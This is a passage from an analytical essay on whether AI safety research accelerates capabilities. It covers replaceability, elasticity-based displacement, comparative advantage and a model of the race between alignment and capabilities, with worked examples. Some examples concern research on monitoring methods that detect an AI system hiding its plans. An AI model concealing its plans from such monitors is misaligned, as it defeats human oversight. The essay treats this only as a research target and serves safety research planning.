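Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected to this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They were responding to Christiano's defence of RLHF, in particular the claim that others would have become increasingly likely to develop it. They argued that even if others would have developed it, taking small steps slightly earlier can have large effects later. They wrote that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and that "Moving an exponential up, even a little, early on can have large downstream consequences".

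They illustrated this with two curves, one of which gets a small boost early on. A line marks the first "lethal" artificial general intelligence, the deadline for solving alignment, and the boosted curve reaches that line much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged the graph in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Its "small" increase brought the deadline forward by a third to a half of the time remaining. To do that, a researcher would have to make as much progress as everyone else combined makes in that time. Shah guessed that this would take something like a new training method that matched GPT-3's performance with only the computing power used for its predecessor, GPT-2. Shah also argued that if capability grows exponentially, thinking about compounding adds nothing, because the acceleration is the time the rest of the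 field would have needed to make the same progress now.

Another commenter traced the confusion to two different gaps between the capability curves with and without a discovery. If the discovery doubles capability today, then at every future date capability will be twice what it would have been, so the vertical gap keeps growing. But the horizontal gap stays the same, so the deadline arrives only one doubling time sooner. Someone who wants to know how much time is left for alignment needs the horizontal gap.

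Conjecture replied that it had meant the graph only as a reminder that effects compound, and that people without perfect information may mistake a large step for a small one. Its example was a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows by 20% a year. After ten years the investment is worth far more than $2 billion, and more than if the discovery had come later. Shah asked why Conjecture was now measuring in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it came.

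By their own figures, the $2 billion grows at 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. Suppose total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate. The extra $2 billion raised it by 2%, which growth alone would have done in about 40 days. Ten years later, total investment has passed $600 billion and the field adds $12.4 billion in about the same 40 days, so the extra money has grown sixfold without moving the field any further ahead in time.

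The commenter who explained the two gaps wondered whether Conjecture's claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a fixed date. The integral rules this out, but early gains do save more time under this kind of growth. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its square, at a rate that would take it to infinity in a year. A 10% jump at the start saves 33 days, while a 10% jump once capability has reached 10 saves only about three, because the field is moving much faster by then. The 33 days don't grow into a larger saving later, and they are already counted when we ask how long the field would have taken without the early jump.

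Shah is right about the mathematics, but Conjecture has a point about the estimate that goes into it. Conjecture argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and those who did faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not have occurred to others for a long time. If a researcher puts the field's delay at a week when it would have been a year, the formula's result will be wrong too.

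### Outside money and outside compute

The rule stops working when a discovery changes how fast the field grows as well as how far along it is. Suppose capability doubles every year and is ten doublings away from a dangerous level. A 1% jump in capability brings that level five days closer. But if the jump also leads to a popular product that attracts investors, and their money permanently raises the growth rate by a tenth, the ten doublings take 9.1 years and the field reaches the dangerous level about eleven months earlier. The further away that level was, the more time is lost, much as Conjecture feared.

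If the money raises growth for only one year, the loss is about 36 days. The calculation should exclude investment that would have come anyway, perhaps in response to a rival's product a few months later. Much of the argument over RLHF and ChatGPT is about this kind of effect.

The rule can also overstate the shift. Suppose capability grows because companies buy more computing power each year, at a pace set by chip factories and budgets and unaffected by how capable today's models are. The growth rate then depends on the date:

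d*C*/d*t* = *g*(*t*)

An early jump *d* raises the whole curve by *d* without making it steeper. If the field would have reached the dangerous level at time *T*, a small jump saves approximately

time shift = *d*/*g*(*T*)

or the size of the jump divided by the rate of progress at the deadline. Say the field gains 1 point a year on some scale now and will be gaining 10 points a year by then. A jump of 0.1 points would have taken the field 36 days today, but it brings the deadline forward by less than four. The early gain gets less important as others speed up, which is the reverse of compounding. If progress slowed to half a point a year instead, because chips ran short for example, the same jump would save 73 days.

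A training method that makes all computing power 1% more effective multiplies capability instead of adding a fixed amount, so the same formula works if *C* stands for the logarithm of effective computing power. The method saves five days if that power is doubling each year at the deadline, and about two and a half days if it is quadrupling.

Real progress probably mixes the two kinds of growth, as in one of the models discussed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In that model, the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, and this labour makes the software more efficient still. When an outside factor such as computing power multiplies the growth rate, a small jump saves the time the field would have needed to make the same progress at its pace when the jump happened, divided by how many times larger that factor is by the deadline. If more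 computing power has tripled the growth rate by then, a jump that would have taken the field five days saves less than two. Shah's estimate needs no such correction in the case that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers, where hardware stays constant and software progress sustains itself.

In one special case, a jump in AI research doesn't bring general AI any closer. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* imagined knowing the exact date on which general AI would arrive. A button would make half of the remaining research happen instantly, and everyone would then stop until the usual course of events had caught up. Pressing it wouldn't change the date. The commenter was discussing overhangs, which are capabilities that existing resources already allow but that nobody has drawn out. Drawing one out now doesn't bring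 general AI closer if others would certainly have done so before the deadline and if seeing it early leads nobody to invest more or have new ideas. The commenter advised anyone who can't be certain of both conditions to leave the overhang alone.

### Two mistakes about the baseline

All of these calculations require an estimate of what others would have done, and writers on careers have described two common mistakes in making it. One is to assume that someone else would have done the job just as well. In a 2015 correction, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes presented replaceability too simply early on. It had suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. But replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than their direct impact. If it is half as large, someone who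 takes a very harmful job still causes a lot of harm. The organisation apologised, partly because it might have put some people off valuable jobs that they thought others would do just as well.

Employers don't always have a replacement ready. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires every qualified person it can find. An applicant who goes elsewhere leaves it with one fewer employee. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that in ordinary job markets one extra worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. Christiano agreed the effect was real, but expected even a firm like Jane Street to raise its standards as more people entered the industry, which would offset part of the effect.

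A researcher can make the same mistake by planning around the most obvious competitor. Suppose a rival team has an even chance of publishing a result next month, and if that team fails, nobody else will publish it for three years. The researcher's work would then bring the result forward by about eighteen months in expectation, although the researcher might well say that someone is "about to" publish.

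The other mistake is to forget what the replaced people do instead. When Sophie takes the charity job, the doctor who would have saved nine lives a week in it works somewhere else. If that doctor goes to an understaffed clinic and saves six, Sophie's decision has made a difference of seven lives a week rather than one. But if the clinic was fully staffed, the doctor displaces somebody else, who also has to find other work. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a person and their replacement for leaving out this chain, and develops a version that considers each step. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated than in Sophie's case. 80,000 Hours suggests that it can be worth taking a role in which you are no better than your replacement, just to free them for other work.

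This chain is part of how a capabilities gain speeds up AI research. In the earlier example, three companies were building a long-term memory when a safety researcher produced one as a by-product of a monitoring method. If the researcher publishes, the companies' engineers can stop working on memory and start on the next problem a few months earlier. The time-shift formula assumes that they do, but the shift will be smaller if they distrust the published design and finish their own.

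Safety researchers can also switch to other problems when someone else takes up theirs. A funder may learn that another laboratory will finish the same monitoring method by the summer as a project it is considering. Funding the project now might bring the method forward by only a few months, but it can also free the other laboratory to work on a problem that nobody had taken up, if that laboratory hears about the project early enough to drop its own version. An estimate of the project's impact should include the results of that work.

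## What supply, demand and comparative advantage show

Sudhir puts the objection to the differential test in terms of supply and demand. People who use the test, Sudhir says, measure value where the demand curve begins, when they should measure it where demand meets supply. Sudhir makes this point in a single clause, with no diagram or numbers.

### Water and diamonds

The idea behind the analogy is marginal value, the value of one more unit given how much people already have. Economists now use it to explain an old puzzle about prices. Smith observed in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that nothing is more useful than water but it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal.

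A demand curve ranks units by what people would pay for them. In a textbook figure, Macmillan's *From Individual Willingness to Pay to Market Demand*, you would pay up to $10 for a first sandwich and $4 for a second, while Jane would pay $6 and $2. From highest to lowest, these values are $10, $6, $4 and $2. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal axis, they form a descending staircase, which becomes a smooth curve with enough buyers. The curve's height at the left edge is the value of the first sandwich.

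A supply curve ranks units by the lowest price at which somebody would make them, so it usually rises. Suppose a café would make one sandwich for $1, a second for $3 and a third for $5. It will sell two, because the second costs $3 and is worth $6 to Jane, while the third costs $5 and you would pay only $4 for it. With smooth curves, trade stops where supply and demand cross, and the price there equals the value of one more unit.

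A teaching page from the University of Toronto compares the value of water and diamonds. Most people facing death from dehydration would spend their whole income on the first unit of water, so its demand curve starts extremely high. But where water is free and there is more than anyone wants, another litre is worth nothing. Diamonds are scarce relative to demand, so one more is worth a lot. Water still has the larger total value, measured by the area under its demand curve.

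### What the analogy gets right

Sudhir's analogy compares advances in AI capabilities to water and advances in AI safety to diamonds. Someone who applies the differential test values a capabilities advance as if it were the first, at the left edge of the graph, while someone who reasons counterfactually values it where supply and demand cross, as one more advance on top of those other people are making.

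Suppose a thousand engineers are working to improve AI systems at long tasks, and two people are looking for a way to detect when a system hides its plans. Another improvement on long tasks would join many that do nearly the same job, while another idea about hidden plans might be the first that works. The two advances could look equally large in a comparison of gross effects but differ greatly in value, and Sudhir is right that the differential test misses this.

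The point where the curves cross shows only what one more unit is worth, though. Somebody who makes a unit may not raise the total by one, because other people may respond by making less. Sudhir's claim that most capabilities advances are "not very counterfactual" is about this response, and the size of the response depends on how steep the two curves are.

### How much one extra unit adds

Take a market in balance, where sellers make *Q* units and buyers take them all at price *p*. Someone then adds one unit and sells it whatever the price. The price must fall slightly, by *x* dollars, before buyers will take it. For each dollar the price falls, suppose buyers take *b* more units and the other sellers make *s* fewer. The new unit must either meet extra demand or replace something that another seller would have made, so

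*bx* + *sx* = 1

The price therefore falls by 1/(*b* + *s*), and the total rises by *bx*, which is *b*/(*b* + *s*).

Economists usually describe these responses as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. The size of the demand elasticity, e_d, is *bp*/*Q*, and the supply elasticity, e_s, is *sp*/*Q*. The factor *p*/*Q* cancels, which leaves the displacement formula:

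increase in the total = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

The rest of the unit, e_s / (e_s + e_d), displaces other people's production.

Suppose a market sells 1,000 units at $100 each, with a demand elasticity (e_d) of 1 and a supply elasticity (e_s) of 4. If the price fell by a dollar, buyers would take 10 more units and other sellers would make 40 fewer. One extra unit therefore lowers the price by two cents, and the total rises by only 0.2 of a unit because other sellers make 0.8 less. If the other sellers had few alternatives, so that e_s was only 0.25, a one-dollar fall in price would make them cut just 2.5 units. The extra unit would then lower the price by eight cents and raise the total by 0.8 of a unit.

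Employers hire whole people, so in a job market these fractions are averages. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives an example in which a newcomer lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If this has an even chance of leading to one more hire, the newcomer adds half a job in expectation. Real employers may ignore a one-cent change, but if a thousand newcomers together would make them respond, each newcomer accounts on average for a thousandth of that response.

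The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Ethical Consumerism* that a single consumer's influence on the price shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, but their influence on the amount supplied does not, because the tiny price change reaches many more people. If the market in the example above were ten times larger, the price would fall by only a fifth of a cent, but ten times as many buyers would respond, so the total would still rise by 0.2.

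### "Someone else will produce it" in the oil market

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same formula for oil taken off the market. If the elasticities of supply and demand are about equal, other producers replace about half of each barrel. Some people, including Americans defending drilling at home, argue that closing an oil well does nothing for the climate because another producer will replace every barrel. Complete replacement would require buyers who don't respond to price at all, or other producers who would supply any amount at the current price. Prest, Fell and colleagues find both implausible.

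When a well in New Mexico closes, nobody can directly observe how much more oil producers in other countries pump as a result, so Prest and colleagues drew elasticities from earlier studies and ran 1.53 million simulations. Closing wells reduced emissions in nearly 99% of them. In their central estimates, the net reduction was 40–50% of the emissions from the closed wells' oil, because extra production elsewhere offset the rest.

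The elasticities are much less certain for research jobs. 80,000 Hours expects an extra banker or consultant to add less than half a job, because people in those industries can easily move to others when wages fall. An extra charity worker probably adds more than half, since people who badly want to work for charities tend to stay. An extra applicant adds none where the number of places is fixed, as in training for British barristers. If safety researchers resemble charity workers and capabilities researchers resemble bankers, an extra safety researcher adds more than an extra capabilities researcher, which would support Sudhir. But 80,000 Hours also expects employers in knowledge industries to change their hiring little when wages change, because they can't easily replace people with anything else. That would lower the figure for both kinds of researcher, although the assumption weakens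 as AI systems do more of the research.

Measured elasticities vary too widely to settle the matter. The same article cites two studies of how many more nurses a hospital attracts by raising pay. One put the supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If e_d were 1, an extra nurse would add about a fifth of a job at a supply elasticity of 3.8 and about nine-tenths of a job at 0.1.

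Kuhn thinks hiring is so opaque that people can hardly ever work out what would have happened without them. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Christiano agreed that this was a reason to distrust simple stories, but didn't see why it should lead people to assume that their work adds a full unit. Without detailed knowledge of a particular employer, Christiano would default to the elasticities. That seems right to me for jobs, but a range of "somewhere between a fifth and nine-tenths" is wide enough for researchers to pick the answer they like.

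A funder who pays for research adds to demand instead of supply, so the supply elasticity replaces the demand elasticity in the numerator of the formula. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* uses e_s / (e_s + e_d) to calculate how much production falls when people buy less of something. With e_d = 1 and e_s = 4, paying for one more unit raises the total by 0.8, while a researcher who supplied one would raise it by only 0.2. If e_s is 0.25, the two figures swap. So when researchers move easily into a field that pays more, funding adds a lot and each extra researcher who joins adds little.

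The answer also depends on how long people have to respond. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, describes how American carmakers responded to the oil shocks of the 1970s by designing and building more efficient cars, but then had to wait for drivers to replace their old ones. Prest and colleagues therefore use long-run elasticities, because elasticities over a few months are often close to zero. Similarly, a laboratory might be able to replace a specialist in two years, but not in a week.

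### Who should do which work

Sudhir also says that the differential test measures absolute advantage when it should measure comparative advantage. Suppose two researchers, Ada and Bram, can each spend a year on either kind of work.

| Researcher | Safety units in a year | Capabilities units in a year | Capabilities units given up per safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Bram | 1 | 10 | 10 |

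Ada would produce more safety and more capabilities than Bram, so she has the absolute advantage in both. But she gives up only two units of capabilities to produce a unit of safety, while Bram gives up ten. Ada therefore has the comparative advantage in safety, and Bram has it in capabilities.

If Ada and Bram each split the year evenly between safety and capabilities, they make 3.5 units of safety and 11 of capabilities. If Bram instead works only on capabilities, and Ada spends a twelfth of the year on capabilities and the rest on safety, they still make 11 units of capabilities but make 5.5 of safety, two more than before.

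The economist David Ricardo gave the classic statement of comparative advantage in *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. In one of his examples, one man makes hats 20% faster than another and shoes 33% faster. Ricardo concludes that both do better if the faster man makes only shoes and the slower man only hats. In his example of trade between countries, Portugal can make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but does best to make wine and buy English cloth.

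Comparative advantage does not depend on what would have happened anyway, although Sudhir conflates it with counterfactual impact. Suppose another laboratory was about to produce five of Ada's six units of safety. Ada's net effect on safety drops to one unit, but the table stays the same and Ada still has the comparative advantage in safety. Or suppose Bram learns to produce seven units of safety a year. Bram now gives up less than one and a half units of capabilities for each unit of safety, so the comparative advantage in safety passes to Bram. Ada's six units are still as counterfactual as before if the other laboratory has no plans to do Ada's work.

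Comparative advantage and counterfactual impact are linked in one situation, when one person's choice of job decides another's. If Ada and Bram are the only candidates for two jobs, one in safety and one in capabilities, Bram gets whichever job Ada doesn't take. Together they produce 6 units of safety and 10 of capabilities if Ada takes the safety job, and 1 and 12 if she takes the capabilities job. Ada's counterfactual impact from choosing safety is therefore 5 more units of safety and 2 fewer of capabilities. The forum post *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* uses a similar case of two friends and two jobs, but calls it rare and argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* also limits the theory to people who closely coordinate to fill a limited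 number of positions, and advises everyone else to do whatever seems to have the most impact at the margin.

Specializing by comparative advantage also makes sense only if people want both products. If capabilities research does more harm than good, Ada and Bram should both work on safety, even though Bram has a comparative advantage in capabilities. Together they would produce seven units of safety research.

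### Where the analogy strains

Price reflects what buyers will pay, and most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm are not the buyers. AI companies compete hard and pay heavily for capabilities, so judged by market price, capabilities might look more like diamonds than water. The analogy works only if the vertical axis shows value to everyone, with harm subtracted, so that the curve can fall below zero.

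Abundance doesn't make another unit of a good unimportant if that unit can do harm. An extra litre of water is precious in a drought and worthless beside a lake, but it does damage in a flood. Similarly, if AI becomes dangerous above some level of capability, an advance that takes it past that level could do more harm than any before it, however many advances people have already made. One person's advance does less harm if others would soon have caught up, because it brings the danger forward by less. Sudhir's claim about replaceable capabilities work can still hold because of this displacement, but the low marginal value of a plentiful good doesn't support it.

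The displacement formula can take account of harm that the price leaves out. Prest and colleagues do this by counting the emissions from the oil that replaces a closed well's. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes emissions of about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Leaving it in the ground saves about 350 if the replacement is typical of the world's oil, but only about 280 if it comes from other oil sands. For someone who adds a harmful unit, the same reasoning gives

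net harm = *h* − *h*′ × e_s / (e_s + e_d)

where *h* is the harm from the added unit and *h*′ the harm from a full unit of what it displaces. With e_s = 4 and e_d = 1, adding a unit that does 10 points of harm to a market where every other unit does the same leaves a net harm of 2. If the displaced work would have done 12.5 points of harm per unit, the net harm is zero, and if it would have done only 5, the net harm is 6. High replaceability is therefore not much comfort to someone whose version is worse than the one it replaces.

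A defender of the differential test could also reject Sudhir's description of it. Reading a value at the left edge of the demand curve requires knowing what the very first capabilities advance was worth, but researchers who apply the test never ask this. They only compare amounts of progress. The more accurate criticism is that the test doesn't measure what progress is worth, so two units of safety count for more than one unit of capabilities whether safety is scarce or plentiful.

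Another difficulty is that Ada and Bram must choose between safety and capabilities, but many real projects, such as RLHF, produce both. A researcher on such a project can't specialise in one and leave the other to somebody else, and one may be much more replaceable than the other. In the earlier example of the monitoring method, the memory was highly replaceable and the monitoring wasn't, so a single figure for the project's replaceability couldn't describe both.

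Ideas also differ from barrels of oil because anyone can copy them. An extra barrel lowers the price, so other producers pump less. A published answer also leads other laboratories to stop working on the problem, but they can then use the answer to solve the next problem sooner. In the displacement formula, one extra unit always raises the total by between zero and one, whereas an idea that others build on can raise it by more than one. This applies to capabilities ideas as much as to safety ideas. Price is no guide either, because a published method is free to use, no matter how valuable it is or how long others would have taken to find it.

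Copying also changes what happens in the long run. Prest and colleagues discuss a model, which they consider unrealistic, where producers eventually extract all the world's oil and prices affect only the timing. In that model, permanently sealing a well saves every barrel in it, because other producers were going to extract all of theirs anyway. Nobody can seal off a discovery like that, so a researcher can often change only its date. The displacement formula doesn't include dates, so we can't tell from a small figure for capabilities research how many weeks of safety work are lost to a particular advance.

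### Why a higher price is not a reason to act

Sudhir also argues that a higher market value for safety than for capabilities is not a principled reason to go ahead. This point applies to ordinary goods too.

A mining company deciding whether to dig for another diamond has to compare the diamond's price with the cost of digging it up. In a competitive market, companies mine until one more diamond costs about as much to dig up as it sells for. Beyond that point digging loses money, even though a diamond still sells for far more than a glass of water.

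Comparing prices can be even less informative for AI. If another unit of capabilities does harm, its value is below zero, so any unit of safety that does some good is worth more. Every safety project would then pass, however much harm came with it. Suppose a unit of safety is worth 10 points and a unit of capabilities does 4 points of harm. A project that adds two units of safety and six of capabilities does 20 points of good and 24 of harm, so it is harmful overall. If it added only three units of capabilities, it would do 8 points more good than harm, before counting the researcher's time. But choosing it would still be a mistake if the researcher could spend that time on another project worth 15 points.

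## A single test that discounts what others would have done

The last example assumed that a unit of safety is worth 10 points and a unit of capabilities does 4 points of harm. Nobody knows values like these, but a simple model of the race between safety and capabilities gives an exchange rate between the two, which a researcher can use to combine the differential and counterfactual tests.

### A race between two totals

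The model comes from a comment in an online discussion that Wentworth started about when alignment researchers should keep their work private. It assumes that powerful AI arrives once the world has done another *C* units of capabilities research. The AI is aligned if people have done another *A* units of alignment research by then, and not otherwise. For every unit of capabilities research, the rest of the world does *R* units of alignment research.

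Suppose *C* is 100 and *R* is 0.2. When AI arrives, the world has done *RC*, or 20, units of alignment. If the problem needed only 10, the AI is aligned with plenty to spare. If it needed 40, the AI is badly short. In general, things go well if *R* is greater than *A*/*C* and badly if it is smaller. (The comment has these two cases the wrong way round, though its rule for judging a paper is right.)

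Now somebody publishes a paper that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities. The rest of the world has only *C* − *c* units of capabilities left to do, and does *R*(*C* − *c*) units of alignment along the way. So

alignment when AI arrives = *R*(*C* − *c*) + *a* = *RC* + (*a* − *Rc*)

The paper changes the total by *a* − *Rc*, so it helps if *a*/*c* is greater than *R*. The *Rc* term is the alignment work that others would have had time to do if the paper hadn't brought AI closer.

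The change doesn't depend on *A* or *C*, which helps because estimates of both are very rough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts alignment at perhaps 10% done, with wide error bars, which would make *A* nine times everything achieved so far. Whatever the true values are, a paper with a positive *a* − *Rc* can't turn a good outcome into a bad one, and usually it won't change the outcome at all. A paper that raises the total from 20 to 22.8 changes the outcome only if the alignment needed lies between those two numbers.

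### Units

A paper can tip the balance only when the race is close, which means that *R* is about equal to *A*/*C*. Putting *A*/*C* in place of *R* turns the rule into

*a*/*A* > *c*/*C*

So in the close cases, a paper helps if it covers a larger share of the alignment still needed (*A*) than of the capabilities still needed (*C*). Suppose *A* is 20 and *C* is 100. A paper with *a* = 3 and *c* = 1 covers 15% of the alignment and 1% of the capabilities, so it helps. A paper with *a* = 1 and *c* = 8 covers 5% of the alignment and 8% of the capabilities, so it does harm.

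Someone who knew *A* and *C* but not *R* would use the same rule. Before either paper, the rest of the world has to produce at least 0.2 units of alignment per unit of capabilities. The first paper alone lowers that requirement to about 0.17 (17 units of alignment over 99 of capabilities), and the second alone raises it to about 0.21 (19 over 92).

The plain differential test requires more safety than capabilities, which means *a*/*c* must be above 1. That threshold is right only if *R* is 1, and *R* depends on the units. If we count capabilities in units ten times as large, the second paper adds one unit of alignment and 0.8 of capabilities, so it passes the plain test even though the paper hasn't changed. *R* becomes 2, and *a* − *Rc* is still −0.6. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't specify how high their safety-capabilities ratio had to be, but in this model it has to be higher than the rest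 of the world's.

A threshold of 1 does work if we measure both kinds of progress in time. Suppose the world makes 10 units of progress on capabilities and 2 on alignment each year. The first paper then brings the solution to alignment forward by 18 months and the arrival of AI by about five weeks. The second brings alignment forward by six months and AI by nearly ten months. A paper helps if it brings alignment forward by more than it brings AI forward, which is the rule *a*/*c* > *R* in different units.

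### What the ratio might be

Nobody has measured *R*, but people have counted papers and researchers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, or one safety article for every 49 others. Ruthenis (2022) uses the same ratio in *Reshaping the AI Industry*. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there were roughly 300 capabilities researchers for each person working on the safety of general AI.

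More recent counts are higher. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, or about one safety paper for every eleven others. The count leaves out the reports, preprints and blog posts where much safety work appears. The non-safety papers include work on fairness and reliability, so the ratio of safety to capabilities papers is higher than one to eleven.

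If an average paper of each kind counts as one unit, these ratios make the rule very lenient. In 2026, a project could advance safety as much as one average safety paper and capabilities as much as ten average capabilities papers, and still pass. At the older ratio, it could advance capabilities as much as 48 papers. One argument in the discussion Wentworth started was that almost anything with some alignment in it is good, because so much other research is pure capabilities.

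But *R* is changing, and today's value may be the wrong one to use. A paper that makes AI arrive sooner removes the last stretch of research everyone else would have done before it arrived, so the amount of alignment work lost depends on the ratio during that stretch. The paper with *a* = 1 and *c* = 8 produces a net gain of 0.28 units at a ratio of 0.09, which is about that of the 2026 conferences. If safety grows to a fifth of all research by the time AI arrives, *R* will be 0.25 and the same paper will produce a net loss of 1 unit.

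### Subtracting what was coming anyway

So far the rule has used gross effects. Now let *s*_a be the share of a project's alignment gain that others would have produced anyway, and *s*_c the same share of its capabilities gain. Only the remainder counts, so the change becomes

(1 − *s*_a)*a* − *R*(1 − *s*_c)*c*

and the project helps if

*a*/*c* > *R* × (1 − *s*_c)/(1 − *s*_a)

If the two shares are equal, they cancel, and the gross rule gives the right answer about whether to go ahead. Sudhir's objection therefore holds only if capabilities work is replaceable and safety work is less so.

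Two projects show how much the verdicts can differ when *R* is 0.2. In the first, a team works on a popular safety problem, such as getting models to refuse dangerous requests, and several larger groups are about to reach the same result. The team also finds a small training shortcut that nobody else was looking for. The second project is the monitoring method described at the beginning, which also produces a long-term memory that three companies are already building.

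| Project | *a* | *c* | *s*_a | *s*_c | Gross change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular safety problem | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | +2.8 | −0.05 |
| Monitoring with memory | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.74 |

The first project looks excellent in gross terms, but it adds only 0.15 units of alignment progress that others would not have made. All of its capabilities gain is new, and the harm from that gain is equivalent to losing 0.2 units of alignment, so the project does slightly more harm than good. The second project adds 0.9 units of new alignment progress. Only 0.8 of its eight units of capabilities are new, and their harm is equivalent to losing 0.16 units of alignment. A funder who looked only at gross effects would choose the first project, even though the second does more good.

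### Where the displaced researchers go

The net figures assume that the people whose work a project replaces do nothing else that counts. For the monitoring project, this means the companies' engineers produce no other capabilities once the memory is public. If they all move on to equally productive capabilities work, the full eight units count, and the change is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7. The project breaks even if they replace slightly more than half of the displaced work with other capabilities work.

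The same correction applies to the first project. The larger safety groups would have produced 2.85 of its three units of alignment, but now they don't need to finish their own version. If they produce even 2% of those 2.85 units through other alignment work instead, the project's net change becomes positive.

If everyone displaced, in both fields, moves on to equally productive work of the same kind, neither field loses anything. The change is again *a* − *Rc*, so the gross test gives the right answer in this case. That somebody else was about to make an advance is therefore not enough reason to discount it. The discount is justified to the extent that the other team wastes its effort on a duplicate or leaves the field.

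The comparison also depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Ruthenis would like existing AI researchers to take up work that advances alignment somewhat, and capabilities no faster than their alternative work would. If someone would have produced eight units of capabilities anyway, switching to the monitoring project adds no capabilities and one unit of alignment. Ruthenis thinks that if a significant fraction of AI researchers advanced alignment at even 5% of a specialist's rate, they might double or triple total progress. For a safety researcher who would otherwise have done a better safety project, the same comparison counts against the monitoring work.

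Ruthenis also argues that the safety field is so small that any capabilities it produces will be negligible. That may be true of most of its work, but it is least likely to be true of work that succeeds. In a comment on Ruthenis's post, Wentworth expected a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment to also be far ahead of everyone else on capabilities, because the two kinds of problem are so closely related.

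### Errors in the estimates

The net rule needs two numbers that the gross rule doesn't, and both are guesses about what other people would have done. If others would have produced 90% of the first project's alignment gain instead of 95%, its net alignment gain is 0.3 units. After subtracting the same 0.2 for capabilities, the total is +0.10 instead of −0.05, so an error of five percentage points reverses the result.

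It could do so because the formula uses 1 − *s*, which doubles when *s* falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A researcher who says a result was "almost certainly" coming anyway may mean 90% or 99%, and the net effect is ten times larger at 90%. Errors in less extreme shares matter less. The monitoring project's net effect, for example, stays positive until *s*_c falls below about 0.44.

These errors won't cancel out over many projects. Researchers are more likely to go ahead with a project if they have underestimated its harm, so the projects that get done tend to be more harmful than the researchers expected. For example, someone who understands how a result could lead to stronger AI may keep quiet about it, so whoever publishes it is more likely to be someone who doesn't see the connection.

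### When progress doesn't add up

Wentworth concluded from the discussion that the ratio only makes sense if units of progress are in some way additive, and suggested two ways they might be. Each piece of research might shorten the time to a solution more or less independently of the rest. Or researchers might have to remove every one of a set of separate obstacles, where removing one doesn't help much with the others.

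Units of research often aren't interchangeable. If alignment requires solving two problems, a third solution to the first is worth nothing while the second is unsolved. Some alignment work also has to happen in sequence, as *A note about differential technological development* argues. Two units of work that many people could have done in parallel may therefore not make up for one that had to come before other work.

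The same difficulty arises with capabilities. One participant in Wentworth's discussion imagined a researcher who publishes a long series of papers, each of doubtful use to anybody. The researcher then sees how to combine them into a clear capabilities advance and decides to keep that last step secret. But 95% of what the advance requires is already public, and anyone might supply the rest. The series as a whole may therefore fail the test, even though each paper passed when the researcher applied it.

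Wentworth thought this overstated the danger. People looking for a piece of software often write their own instead of finishing somebody else's library, even if it is 95% complete. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind an advance would cut about 10% off the average wait before an outsider built it, and that publishing all of them would cut perhaps 20%, as long as the author didn't also give an impressive demonstration. If these guesses are roughly right, *c* may depend little on how much material a paper contains.

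### Why a better ratio may not be enough

Wentworth also rejected the idea that improving the ratio is, on its own, a plan for surviving. In the model, if alignment needs 50 units and the world is on course for 20, a paper that adds 2.8 still leaves it 27.2 short. Closing the original gap of 30 would take eleven such papers. A field could therefore apply the rule correctly to every project, improve the ratio every year and still fall short of what alignment needs.

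This doesn't make the rule wrong about which of two papers is better, but it does mean that people who think the gap is very wide should care about other things. The commenter who proposed the model considered somebody so pessimistic that their only hope was an extraordinary stroke of luck. That person would want to delay all research as long as possible, to leave more time for the luck. They would count *c* as harm and give *a* almost no weight, so the monitoring method would look bad to them unless its memory was almost entirely replaceable. They might also favour research that persuades people around the world to take AI risk seriously, though the model doesn't count the main benefit of such research.

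### Open, delayed or private release

After getting a result, a researcher still has to choose who sees it. The rule applies to this choice too, with telling nobody as the baseline. Here *a* and *c* are what other people gain from seeing the result, and *s*_a and *s*_c are the shares of those gains they would have made without it.

Suppose the monitoring method is finished, and its author can publish it now, publish it in six months, or show it only to a few trusted researchers. Hobbhahn and Chan would start with the last option for risky work. The net gains in this table are invented, but they fit the earlier example.

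| Release | Net alignment | Net capabilities | Change at *R* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, now | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.74 |
| Open, in six months | 0.85 | 0.10 | +0.83 |
| Private | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

Waiting six months is slightly better than publishing at once, because by then the companies have their own memory and learn little from the paper. If no company had been working on the memory, all eight units would be new whenever the author published. Open release would then change the total by −0.70 now or −0.75 in six months, and private sharing would be the only good option of the three. A delay is useful only if other people will catch up in the meantime, since otherwise it just postpones the harm.

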